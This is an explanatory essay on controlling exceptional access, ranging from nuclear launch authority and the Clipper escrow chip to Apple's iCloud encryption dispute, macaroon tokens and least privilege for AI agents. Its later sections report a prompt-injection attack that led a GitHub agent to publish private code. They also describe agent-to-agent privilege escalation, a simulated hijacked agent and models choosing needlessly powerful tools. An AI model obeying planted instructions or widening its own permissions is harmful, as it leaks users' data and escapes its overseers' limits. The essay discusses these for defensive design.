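Britain has never required a code from shore to fire its submarines' missiles. Each missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Britain is small and its leaders are concentrated in London, so if firing required a code, an enemy might hope to disable the force with one strike. The Royal Navy also objected to the implication that its officers might disobey orders. The air force relied on procedure too, and until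 1998 it kept a bomb, the WE.177, that crews armed with a simple key and no code.

The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of PAL technology in 1971. According to Bellovin, it preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", with the army, the KGB and a political officer sharing control.

### The person at the top

A coded lock restrains only people who don't control the code. In the United States, the president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement. The president carries a card with codes that prove the president's identity but don't unlock the weapons. Once officers have confirmed the order, the military sends crews the codes they need. The locks therefore make it harder for others to use the weapons without the president, but they don't restrain the president.

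Presidential control over the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint. Harry Truman took control of the decision after the bombing of Nagasaki, and said in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. A policy adopted that September formally reserved the decision for the president. Knight-Boyle explains that the main argument for the rule later changed from preventing use to allowing a fast response to a surprise attack.

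During missile training in late 1973, when Richard Nixon was in office, Harold Hering asked his question about the president's sanity. That November, Nixon told a group of congressmen that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) opens with this remark. At Hering's hearing, the Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being".

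The Air Force had a practical reason for its position. If each crew judged the president's sanity for itself, some would refuse a proper order, and an enemy might count on that. This argues against letting launch officers check the president's order, but it doesn't settle whether someone closer to the president should.

The risk of requiring a second official's consent depends largely on who starts the process. Feaver, quoted by Knight-Boyle, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. In the first, missiles may be minutes away, and a second official who is slow or dead could prevent any response. In the second, nobody has attacked, and there is usually time for another person to consider the order. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) accordingly called for major changes to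 constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause. Requiring a second consent for first use would add little delay, though a president could try to avoid it by claiming that an attack was imminent.

The obstacle is more political than technical, since a code split between two officials could enforce such a rule. Presidents from Truman onward refused to let even close allies limit their freedom to act, and promised at most to consult them if time allowed. Other countries have mostly made the same choice. Wellerstein (2020) finds that in practically every nuclear-armed state, a single leader appears to hold the authority to order nuclear use.

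## Keys held in escrow for exceptional access

Governments want access to other people's encrypted calls, messages and files in emergencies and criminal investigations. One way to provide it is *key escrow*, in which a third party holds a copy of a decryption key and releases it under set conditions. Key escrow is a form of *exceptional access*, which means any built-in method that lets someone other than the users read encrypted data when the law allows it.

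Escrow is common, and rarely controversial, when people arrange it for their own keys. A company that encrypts its laptops keeps recovery keys so it can still read the files of an employee who dies or forgets a password. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting keeps the keys to most iCloud data only on the user's devices. Users must set up a recovery key or name a recovery contact before turning it on, because Apple can no longer restore their access if they lose it, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

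In these cases the owner chooses who holds the key and suffers most of the loss if the copy leaks, so the owner has a reason to weigh the risk. When a government imposes escrow, the owner has no say over who holds the key and usually must not find out that anyone has used it. Businesses want to recover stored files and hardly ever need to decrypt an old phone call, whereas investigators want to decrypt live calls, quickly and in secret.

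### Splitting a key with Shamir's scheme

A key with one holder is lost if that holder's safe burns down, and giving copies to several holders creates more places to steal it from. Physical locks are an impractical solution. Suppose eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be at least one lock that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

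Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret*, used this puzzle in 1979 to introduce a threshold scheme in which each holder needs only one number. The scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. To share the secret number 5 among three people so that any two can recover it:

1. Choose a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders, such as 17. Do all the arithmetic *modulo* 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.
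2. Choose a slope at random, say 3. This gives the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*, where the secret is the value at *x* = 0.
3. Give the first holder *f*(1) = 8, the second *f*(2) = 11 and the third *f*(3) = 14.

If the first and third holders combine their shares, they can calculate the slope, (14 − 8)/(3 − 1) = 3, and subtract it from 8 to get the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. Any other pair can also find the secret from their two shares.

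One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line passes through 8 at *x* = 1. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 8, or 12 with a slope of 13, because 12 + 13 = 25 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. The remainders are necessary because, in ordinary arithmetic, a holder who knew that the slope was positive could rule out every secret of 8 or more.

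To require *k* holders instead of two, the administrator replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1, a curve that *k* points determine. Shamir also pointed out that an administrator can replace the shares without changing the secret. With a new slope of 10, the shares become 15, 8 and 1. A thief who combined the first holder's old share, 8, with the second holder's new share, also 8, would calculate a slope of zero and the wrong secret, 8. If the administrator replaces the shares regularly, a thief must therefore steal enough of them between replacements. An administrator can also give some people more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company requires three shares to sign a cheque and gives the president three, each vice-president two and each other executive one.

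Splitting a key among several holders protects it only until they combine their shares. Whoever controls the computer that combines them can copy the whole key and use it without the holders from then on. In *threshold decryption*, each holder instead applies a share to the encrypted message, and only the results are combined, so nobody ever assembles the key. The difference matters for any emergency grant. For example, a defender AI that received an assembled key could keep it, but if the holders carried out the operation themselves, the AI would get only the result.

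### How the Clipper chip was meant to work

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls. US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The government announced the chip in April 1993. It used a strong secret cipher, but the government could obtain the key to any chip.

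*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, described the system in 1994. Smid managed the programme and Denning was one of its outside reviewers, so their account shows how its supporters expected it to work.

In a secure room, a computer generated an 80-bit *unit key* for each chip and split it into two components. Neither component gave any information about the key, as with the split code in the previous section. One went to NIST and the other to the Treasury Department. Officers from both agencies had to be present, and everyone had to leave if either agency's last officer did. Recovering the key required both components, so each agency also kept copies of its component at a backup site.

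When two people made an encrypted call, their devices agreed on a temporary *session key*. Each chip then sent a Law Enforcement Access Field with the call.

| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the chip | 32 bits | Showed agents which unit key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Let agents who had the unit key decrypt the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Let the receiving chip detect a false or damaged field |

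The chip encrypted all 128 bits again with a *family key* that every Clipper chip contained. The receiving chip decrypted nothing until it had accepted a field.

To listen to a suspect, agents would go through these steps:

1. They get a court order for the wiretap and find that the calls are encrypted.
2. A special computer, the decrypt processor, uses the family key to open the access field and read the chip's identifier.
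3. The agents send the identifier to both escrow agencies, with a certificate stating the legal authority for the wiretap, how long it lasts and which decrypt processor they will use. A government lawyer confirms that the wiretap is authorized.
4. Two officers from each agency carry the components to the agents on disks. They check the processor's serial number, load the components and enter the date on which the order expires.
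5. The processor combines the components into the unit key, which decrypts the session key of each call. It can also decrypt calls recorded since the wiretap began.
6. By the expiry date, the agents erase the unit key. The agencies receive a confirmation, and alert the Justice Department if it does not arrive.

The procedure combined most of the safeguards described so far, including two approvers, split keys, logs and an end date. But a unit key could decrypt every call its chip had ever made or would make, so only the erasure of the key and the audit kept agents within the dates the judge had approved. In the first version, an officer had to give the command to erase the key. The designers planned to automate that step and to cut the time from certificate to decryption to two hours.

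### Blaze's 65,000 guesses

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, asked what stopped someone from using the cipher without sending a working access field. The NSA lent him prototype cards containing a more advanced chip from the same family and agreed to let him publish his findings.

The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check the field's 16-bit checksum but not whether the field contained the right session key. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a sender could therefore generate random 128-bit strings and test them on the sender's own card until one passed. Each string had a 1 in 2¹⁶ (65,536) chance of passing.

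Forging a field with a valid checksum takes 65,536 attempts on average. At 38 milliseconds each, Blaze's equipment needed about 42 minutes, and he calculated that 60 cards running in parallel could do it in under 45 seconds. The receiving chip would accept the forged field and decrypt the message normally. Agents who opened the field would see a valid checksum, but the identifier and session key would be random numbers.

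A 42-minute wait was impractical before a phone call but hardly mattered for email or stored files. In June 1994, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* stressed that the attack did not let anyone read other people's messages. It added that the government had known that determined users could disable the access feature, and that they would more likely use a simpler method, such as a second encryption device. This was a fair defence of the checksum, but in making it NIST conceded that criminals could avoid the whole scheme.

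Blaze considered several repairs:

- A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search with one card to about five years. To make room for it, the chip could have left 16 bits out of the encrypted session key, and agents would have had to guess those.
- A chip could have locked itself after too many bad fields, like the later nuclear locks. But anyone who could add noise to the line could then have disabled an honest user's phone.

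Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* describes an attack that neither repair would have stopped. They tested it on two real Clipper chips by attaching the access field from one chip's session to messages from the other. A criminal who had talked to an honest person could reuse that person's field in a later conversation with an accomplice. The checksum would match because the field was genuine, but the field would identify the wrong chip. The escrow agencies would then release an innocent person's key, even though both approvers had followed the procedure.

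### Why the government gave up

In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) doubted that his earlier paper caused Clipper's failure, even though it made the front page of the *New York Times*. Clipper required special hardware just as ordinary software was making encryption almost free. Only AT&T ever sold a full product based on it, at more than $1,000 per device, and the government bought many of them as an incentive. Users also had to trust a secret cipher and a growing database of everyone's keys.

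The government promoted escrow mainly through export controls. American companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and the government offered easier terms for escrowed products. It tried several new versions under the name "key recovery", but by the end of the decade it had given up and relaxed the export rules. NIST retired the Clipper standard as obsolete in 2015, according to *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip*.

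### Objections to any built-in access

Better engineering might have fixed Clipper's checksum, but *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, by Abelson, Anderson and nine colleagues (1997), examined the risks and costs of any system that gives governments access to encrypted data. The same eleven experts and four others returned to the question in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), when American and British officials were again asking for access.

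The first objection was that exceptional access adds new ways for a system to fail. Modern messaging apps delete each key soon after use, so that someone who breaks into a phone today cannot decrypt messages recorded last year, a property called *forward secrecy*. Escrow requires somebody to keep a key that can still open those messages. It also adds software to store keys, check warrants and deliver the results, and any of that software may contain a mistake like the one Blaze found.

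Storing many keys together also creates an unusually valuable target. Suppose a million people keep their own keys, and each has a 1% chance of having theirs stolen in a given year. On average, thieves get 10,000 keys. If one database holds all million keys and has a 1% chance of being breached that year, the average is still 10,000, but a single breach exposes every key. A foreign intelligence service will spend far more to break into that database than into any one phone, so the chance of a breach is unlikely to stay at 1%.

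The last objection is that if a company can open messages for one government, others will demand the same, including some that jail journalists. Each additional government with access also adds risk. If 20 governments each had an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of their access, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Splitting each government's key between two agencies would reduce that risk, but not the risk from a corrupt government or from a forged request that both agencies accept.

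These arguments are about likelihood and scale, and they don't prove that a system whose benefits exceed its risks is impossible. In their report, the experts themselves asked governments to publish a specific design so that others could examine it.

### What Salt Typhoon shows

The best recent evidence of such risks comes from wiretap systems. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American phone companies to be able to conduct court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into American carriers, at least nine by the White House's eventual count. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was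 subject to law enforcement requests under court orders.

This supports the rich-target argument, because large companies with a legal duty to protect their wiretap systems did not keep a foreign government out of them. The stolen material could be especially useful to spies, since a government may learn from a list of wiretap targets which of its agents the FBI has discovered.

The intrusion is weaker evidence about key escrow itself. The hackers got deep into the carriers' networks, partly through poorly maintained routers, and public accounts do not establish that they got in through the wiretap systems. The carriers would have been worth attacking even without those systems. The hackers also did not steal a database of keys. Wiretap systems deliver ordinary calls and texts that the carrier can already read, whereas Clipper's key components sat in safes at two agencies and people had to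 carry them. A well-run escrow system might have been much harder to break into, although meeting the two-hour target would have required replacing the safes and couriers with networked computers.

Salt Typhoon more clearly shows the value of encryption that carriers can't undo. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use *end-to-end encrypted* messaging, in which only the participants' devices have the keys.

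### The case for access

Supporters of access argue that a court can already authorize a search of almost anything else, so a company whose encryption makes a warrant useless has in effect overruled a judge. After the November 2026 ruling on Apple described below, a British government spokesperson said that a judge can authorize access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different (quoted in full in Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Denning and Smid also argued that wiretaps had been essential against organized crime, corruption and terrorism.

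Critics reply that police have other methods. Blaze noted that American authorities reported 3,194 wiretaps for 2010, and that they encountered encryption in only six, where it never prevented them from recovering evidence. Those figures are now a poor guide, because they predate the spread of end-to-end encryption to the most popular messaging apps. They also leave out wiretaps that police never requested because they expected to get nothing. Blaze's explanation, that decrypted messages usually exist somewhere on a phone or computer that investigators can break into, has held up better. Investigators can do this to chosen targets but not to everybody at once. However, it takes skill that a small police force may lack, and it gives governments a reason to leave security flaws unrepaired.

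In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested a method that doesn't require escrowed keys. A messaging company already tells each phone which people, and which keys, belong to a conversation. It could secretly add an investigator as another participant and suppress the notice that someone has joined. They compared this to clipping a listening device to an old telephone line. According to Martin, they also argued that the details of any such scheme would probably become public, and that criminals would not simply switch services when that happened.

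The "ghost" proposal, as critics named it, leaves the encryption intact and creates no database of keys to steal. It also exposes only messages sent after the listener is added. But users could no longer trust their phones to show who is in a conversation, and a thief or corrupt employee who controlled the feature could add listeners too, so the risk moves from stored keys to the company's software. Apple, Google, Microsoft, WhatsApp and others signed an open letter against the proposal in 2019.

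### Access that needs the device or costs money

Other designers tried to make mass surveillance physically or financially impossible, so that preventing it would not depend on an approver's honesty. Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed that each phone store its passcode encrypted so that only the manufacturer could decrypt it. Police who had seized the phone and obtained a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it and send it back. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently freeze it, so that nobody could alter the evidence or secretly return the phone to its owner.

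Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, added a delay in a 2018 design. The phone would release what investigators needed only after they had held it continuously for a period such as 72 hours, so a border guard who took a phone for an hour would get nothing.

Both ideas considerably narrow the access being granted. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key under Ozzie's scheme would still have to steal phones one at a time, and the victims would notice. But the manufacturer would need to use its key often, perhaps thousands of times a year, which makes it harder to protect than a key that stays in a vault. The designs also don't help with live wiretaps. That may be acceptable to a police force that mainly wants to open the phones of people it has arrested.

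Wright and Varia took a different approach in *Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018), weakening the encryption by a calculated amount so that a government could break it with brute computing power at great expense. They estimated that designers could set a starting cost of $100 million to several billion dollars, plus $1,000 to $1 million for each message. At $1,000 per message, reading one message from each of ten million people would add $10 billion to the starting cost, while reading 50 messages from a kidnapper would add $50,000.

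The price limits use without requiring an approver, a key holder or a log. This limit weakens over time because computing gets cheaper and recorded messages can be stored and read later. If the cost halved every two years, a message that costs $1,000 to read now would cost about $31 in ten years. A rich foreign government could also afford the initial price, while a poor country's police could not.

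### Britain's orders to Apple

The most important current dispute is whether a company may stop holding the keys to its customers' data. By default, Apple holds the keys to most iCloud data in its own data centres, so it can decrypt a customer's backup when it receives a lawful request. Apple cannot do this for customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection.

In January 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a *technical capability notice*, an order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Press reports revealed the notice the following month. A later court filing, based on facts assumed for the case, described it as covering all iCloud users worldwide. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that it required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable".

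Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users on 21 February 2025. According to Apple's announcement, ten types of data, including backups, photos and notes, went back to encryption with keys that Apple holds, while 15 others stayed end-to-end encrypted. Martin judges that the withdrawal amounted to compliance in Britain.

Britain's order soon illustrated the objection about many governments. Donald Trump compared it to something "you hear about with China", and the US director of national intelligence ordered a legal review. Britain then withdrew the order and issued a second, which reportedly covered only British users. In October 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's challenge to the first order because circumstances had changed. Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access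 to iCloud data* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, and rejected the claim that admitting this would harm national security. The judges found that officials had authorized briefings to newspapers while the government refused to confirm the notice. They did not publish its contents or decide whether it was lawful. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reports that the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The tribunal can hear arguments entirely in public on whether the government may use this power to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

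The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has used for years. Apple says it has never built a backdoor or a master key. Both statements can be true, because Apple already acts as an escrow holder for customers who use the default protection. The government wants Apple to keep that role, while Apple wants to let customers choose storage with no escrow holder.

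The order has had less effect on British customers who had already turned the feature on. Apple cannot turn it off for them, because only their devices have the keys. It says they will have to turn it off themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts, but by late November 2026 it had set no deadline. A government can withdraw a company's permission to offer a service within weeks, but that does not restore the company's ability to read data that customers have already encrypted.

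Other governments are considering similar powers. The European Commission's June 2025 plan for lawful access to data promised a technology roadmap on encryption, and decryption tools for the police agency Europol from 2030. Canada's Bill C-2, proposed the same month, would let the government order service providers to build and maintain ways for authorities to get information. Providers would not have to comply if doing so introduced a "systemic vulnerability" into their protections. How well this exception would protect users depends on how that term is defined. The government could not require escrow if any key held for the authorities counts as a systemic vulnerability. But if only a proven security flaw counts, an order could have required Clipper until Blaze found a flaw in it.

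## Granting only the narrow power the emergency needs

Clipper's escrow agencies could not release anything narrower than a chip's whole unit key, and ordinary computer systems often have the same problem. An engineer who needs to restart one server in an emergency gets a full administrator's account because the system offers no smaller permission.

### Access lists and capability tokens

In computer science, an *access matrix* is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, server or other resource. Each cell shows what that user or program may do with that resource.

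Most systems store the matrix by column, so each resource has an *access list* of who may use it. When a program tries to open a file, the system identifies who is making the request and looks for that name on the file's list.

Capability tokens store the access matrix by row. Each token specifies a resource and the permitted ways to use it, and anyone who presents the token can use the resource in those ways, just as anyone with a car key can drive the car. According to the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017), the idea probably originated in a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn.

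Access lists and tokens can describe the same permissions, but they work differently in an emergency. If an outside contractor needs to restart a server, someone in charge of the server's access list must add the contractor and later remember to remove them. With tokens, anyone who holds one that allows a restart can pass it to the contractor. This is faster, but the server's owner may not know who has a token, whereas an access list shows who can get in.

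### The confused deputy

The classic argument for tokens is a story from the 1970s that Hardy (1988) calls "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare rented out computer time and had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers let it write to any file there. The directory also contained the company's billing records.

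Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a *confused deputy* because it acted for both the company and the user but could not specify whose permission it was using for each file. The obvious repairs did not work well. Barring the compiler from writing to the billing file would still leave other sensitive files exposed, and barring it from writing anywhere in the directory would block people with a legitimate reason to save output there. The engineers added a command for switching between the two permissions, but some programs needed more than two. By the end, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

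With capability tokens, the user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file instead of typing its name. A user who cannot write to the billing file would have no such token to give. The compiler would keep a separate token for the statistics file and use it only for statistics.

AI agents can be confused deputies too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a reported attack on agents that work with GitHub, where programmers store code in project folders called repositories. An attacker wrote an instruction in a public repository, and an agent that read it copied and published code from its user's private repositories. The agent could do this because its credential covered every repository the user could reach.

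One agent can also misuse another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can send a message that gets a second agent to use tools the first does not have. The paper's defence labels every agent, tool and data source, tracks how information moves between them, and uses fixed rules to block forbidden paths. The researchers chose fixed rules because attackers can also deceive a language model that is meant to catch attacks. The defence stopped every attack in their tests.

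Tokens alone protect an AI agent less well than they would have protected Tymshare. The compiler's programmers decided which token it would use for each job, but an agent chooses among its tokens partly based on text it has read, which an attacker may have written. It is safest not to give the agent the dangerous token at all, which requires a way to make narrower ones.

### How a macaroon works

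To attenuate a permission is to pass on a narrower version of it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can attenuate without contacting the service that issued it.

Macaroons are signed with HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the code.

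Suppose an engineer has a macaroon for restarting any of a company's servers. During an attack, a defender AI needs to restart one of them.

1. The service that controls the servers has a secret key *K*. When it issued the engineer's macaroon, it gave it an identifier, "restart servers, token 7", and the signature *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier).
2. The engineer adds the condition "only server 12" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only server 12").
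3. The engineer adds "before 15:00", with *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "before 15:00").
4. The engineer adds "for incident 481", with *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "for incident 481").
5. The defender receives the identifier, the three conditions and *s*₃, but none of the earlier signatures.

When the defender presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with *s*₃. It then checks each condition. It accepts a request to restart server 12 at 14:40, but rejects a request to restart server 13, or to restart server 12 at 15:01.

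The defender can narrow the macaroon further by using *s*₃ as the key for another condition. To remove "for incident 481", it would need *s*₂, which it cannot work out from *s*₃. If it changed 15:00 to 18:00, the signatures would no longer match. Adding "before 18:00" would not extend the deadline, because the service enforces both time limits.

A condition is useful only if the service can check it. The service can check the time and the server's number on its own, but not whether incident 481 is still open. Macaroons can therefore require fresh proof from a third party, such as the company's incident tracker. If the incident closes at 14:30, the tracker stops issuing proofs and the macaroon stops working before it expires. The same method can require a second person's approval, which builds dual authorization into the token.

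A thief who copies a macaroon can use it, although a condition can tie it to a particular network address. Verifying a standard macaroon requires the secret key, so an outside auditor can't do it. The engineer also still holds the original macaroon, which can restart every server. A permission that looks narrow may have wide effects, for example if server 12 runs the login system for the whole company.

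### When a grant includes the power to grant

Adding conditions to a macaroon can only reduce what it permits. Many emergency grants instead let the holder expand access by creating accounts or changing other people's permissions. Someone approving such a grant would want to know who could end up with which permissions.

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this question in 1976. Their model consists of an access matrix and a list of commands for changing it. Each command checks that certain permissions are present, then adds or removes permissions, users or resources. One command might let the owner of a file give anyone else permission to read it. A permission *leaks* if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every such system, whether a given permission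 can leak.

The proof uses an access matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer with an unlimited tape. Entries in the matrix stand for symbols on the tape, and commands reproduce the machine's steps, adding a row and column whenever the machine uses more tape. The commands leak a chosen permission if and only if the machine stops. A procedure that could always predict leaks could also predict whether any program will stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

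Some real systems are still predictable in principle. If nobody can add users or resources, the matrix has a finite number of possible states, and a program could check them all. In practice there may be far too many to check, since even ten users, ten resources and three kinds of permission give 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

More restricted models are easier to analyse. In the *take-grant* model, *take* lets one program copy any permission that another holds, and *grant* lets it give another program any permission of its own. These rules are the same in every system, so software can decide whether a permission can spread by looking for certain paths between programs. The search time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

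The results can still be surprising. Suppose a defender AI can grant permissions to a clean-up program but cannot take any from it. The clean-up program can delete backups, and the defender cannot. It looks as if permissions can flow only from the defender to the clean-up program, but if the two cooperate, the defender can get the power to delete backups:

1. The defender creates a third program, with the power both to take permissions from it and to grant permissions to it.
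2. It gives the clean-up program the power to grant permissions to this third program.
3. The clean-up program grants the third program permission to delete backups.
4. The defender takes that permission from the third program.

An emergency grant should leave out the power to grant permissions wherever possible. A defender responding to stolen accounts could be allowed to disable accounts but not to create them, restore them or expand their permissions. In the Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman model, commands that only remove permissions cannot leak any. But a defender could still lock out its supervisors by disabling their accounts, so the grant needs to exclude those accounts too.

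### How far practice is from least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa support their case with three figures: accounts use 1% of their cloud permissions, 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows have too much privilege, and six of eleven AI models chose needlessly powerful tools in more than 30% of cases. All three are evidence of a real problem, but they measure different things.

The 1% comes from a Microsoft blog post (2023) about its own *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). Microsoft analysed more than 500 risk assessments of cloud systems, covering accounts that belonged to both people and programs. Over 60% of the accounts had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and over half had every permission on every resource. More than 40,000 permissions were available, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 of them would still have used only 1%.

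Microsoft was also selling a product that finds and removes unused permissions. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the figure at 2%, and another security company, Permiso, found 5.3% across users and roles in 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*. The share is small in every count, but an unused permission may still be needed, since people may go years without using one meant for emergencies. Such a permission should be available on request rather than as a standing privilege.

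*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs such as testing each change to a program. Only about 900 used the setting that specifies permissions. The other 99.8% kept GitHub's default, which allowed them to change the code in the repository. The researchers counted all of these as over-privileged without measuring what each one needed, and some workflows do need to change code.

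The setting was also new, since GitHub (2021) announced it in April 2021 and the researchers' search for repositories ended that July. In February 2023 GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organisations but did not change it for existing ones. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, followed 18,938 workflows in established projects. The share that specified no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. Most developers still had not used the setting, so the default probably matters more than any advice about least privilege.

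The figure on AI models is the most direct measurement of the three, because the experimenters knew a weaker tool would work. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three that were more powerful, and any of the six could complete it. The ordinary tools first returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. An agent failed the test if it used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

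Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose a powerful tool in 64.9% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these and may do better. The agents' response to errors is more worrying for emergencies, because many ordinary tools may be failing at once during an attack. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

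Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. That is still far too high to rely on the agent to limit itself, so something outside the agent has to enforce the limits.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a system in which an agent's permissions can stretch when a task requires it and then shrink back. They call this *elastic least privilege*. A separate program, the issuer, controls the agent's credentials and enforces five limits:

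- The *baseline* is the small set of permissions the agent always has.
- The *envelope* is the most it can obtain without a change of policy by its owner.
- The *ceiling* forbids certain actions and combinations of access at any price.
- Every extra permission is a *lease* and ends by itself. In their example, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- A *budget* pays for extra permissions by the minute and gradually refills. If it runs out, the agent falls back to its baseline.

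The price depends partly on how powerful the permissions are. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The issuer multiplies the total weight by a factor that rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the example, the ceiling forbids an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. The factor is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of that combination the agent already has.

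Suppose a coding agent's baseline lets it read public bug reports. Anyone can write these, so the agent has untrusted input, which is one of the three elements. The multiplier is therefore 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and permission to read the program's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. If the agent also gets permission to change the public code, it has two of the three elements, and the multiplier rises to 3. The read and write permissions then use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third element.

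The budget in this example holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the agent can keep reading but has a reason to give up write access quickly. An agent that reads first, asks for write access when it is ready to fix the fault, and returns both permissions afterwards uses 93 units and holds write access for six minutes. Taking both permissions at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would use 240 units.

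The example also includes a hijacked agent that follows an instruction planted in a bug report and starts collecting private code. Each repeated request uses more of its budget, so it gets access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out. The ceiling stops it from publishing what it found, even after its access to the private code has ended.

All of this comes from a short simulation with numbers chosen to illustrate the idea. The scheme as a whole is untested, but the proposal's lead author and others have tested whether one part of it, showing agents how powerful each tool is, helps them choose better. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the 544 tasks with eight models and gave each tool a label such as "administer, cost 9/10", but did not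 enforce the labels.

Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, using a powerful tool too early in 19.1% of tasks, down from 38.4%. But it mostly just tried each ordinary tool once before using a powerful one, even though retrying any of them would have worked. The share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. That share reached 51.1% when the researchers also told it to follow least privilege and retry ordinary tools first. Labels about response time, added as a control, did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model. Visible costs therefore seem to help, but not enough to replace enforcement.

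The proposal would be hard to apply to a defender AI for two reasons. First, the AI has to read data that attackers may have written, look at sensitive logs, and change the systems it protects, and the example's ceiling forbids that combination. Its owner would have to approve an exception, or split the work between one program that reads the raw data and another that acts on a cleaned-up summary. Second, rising prices are a problem because a real attack on fifty machines produces the same burst of requests as a hijacked agent. The owner can add to the budget, but that takes time, and an attacker could drain the budget beforehand with false alarms.

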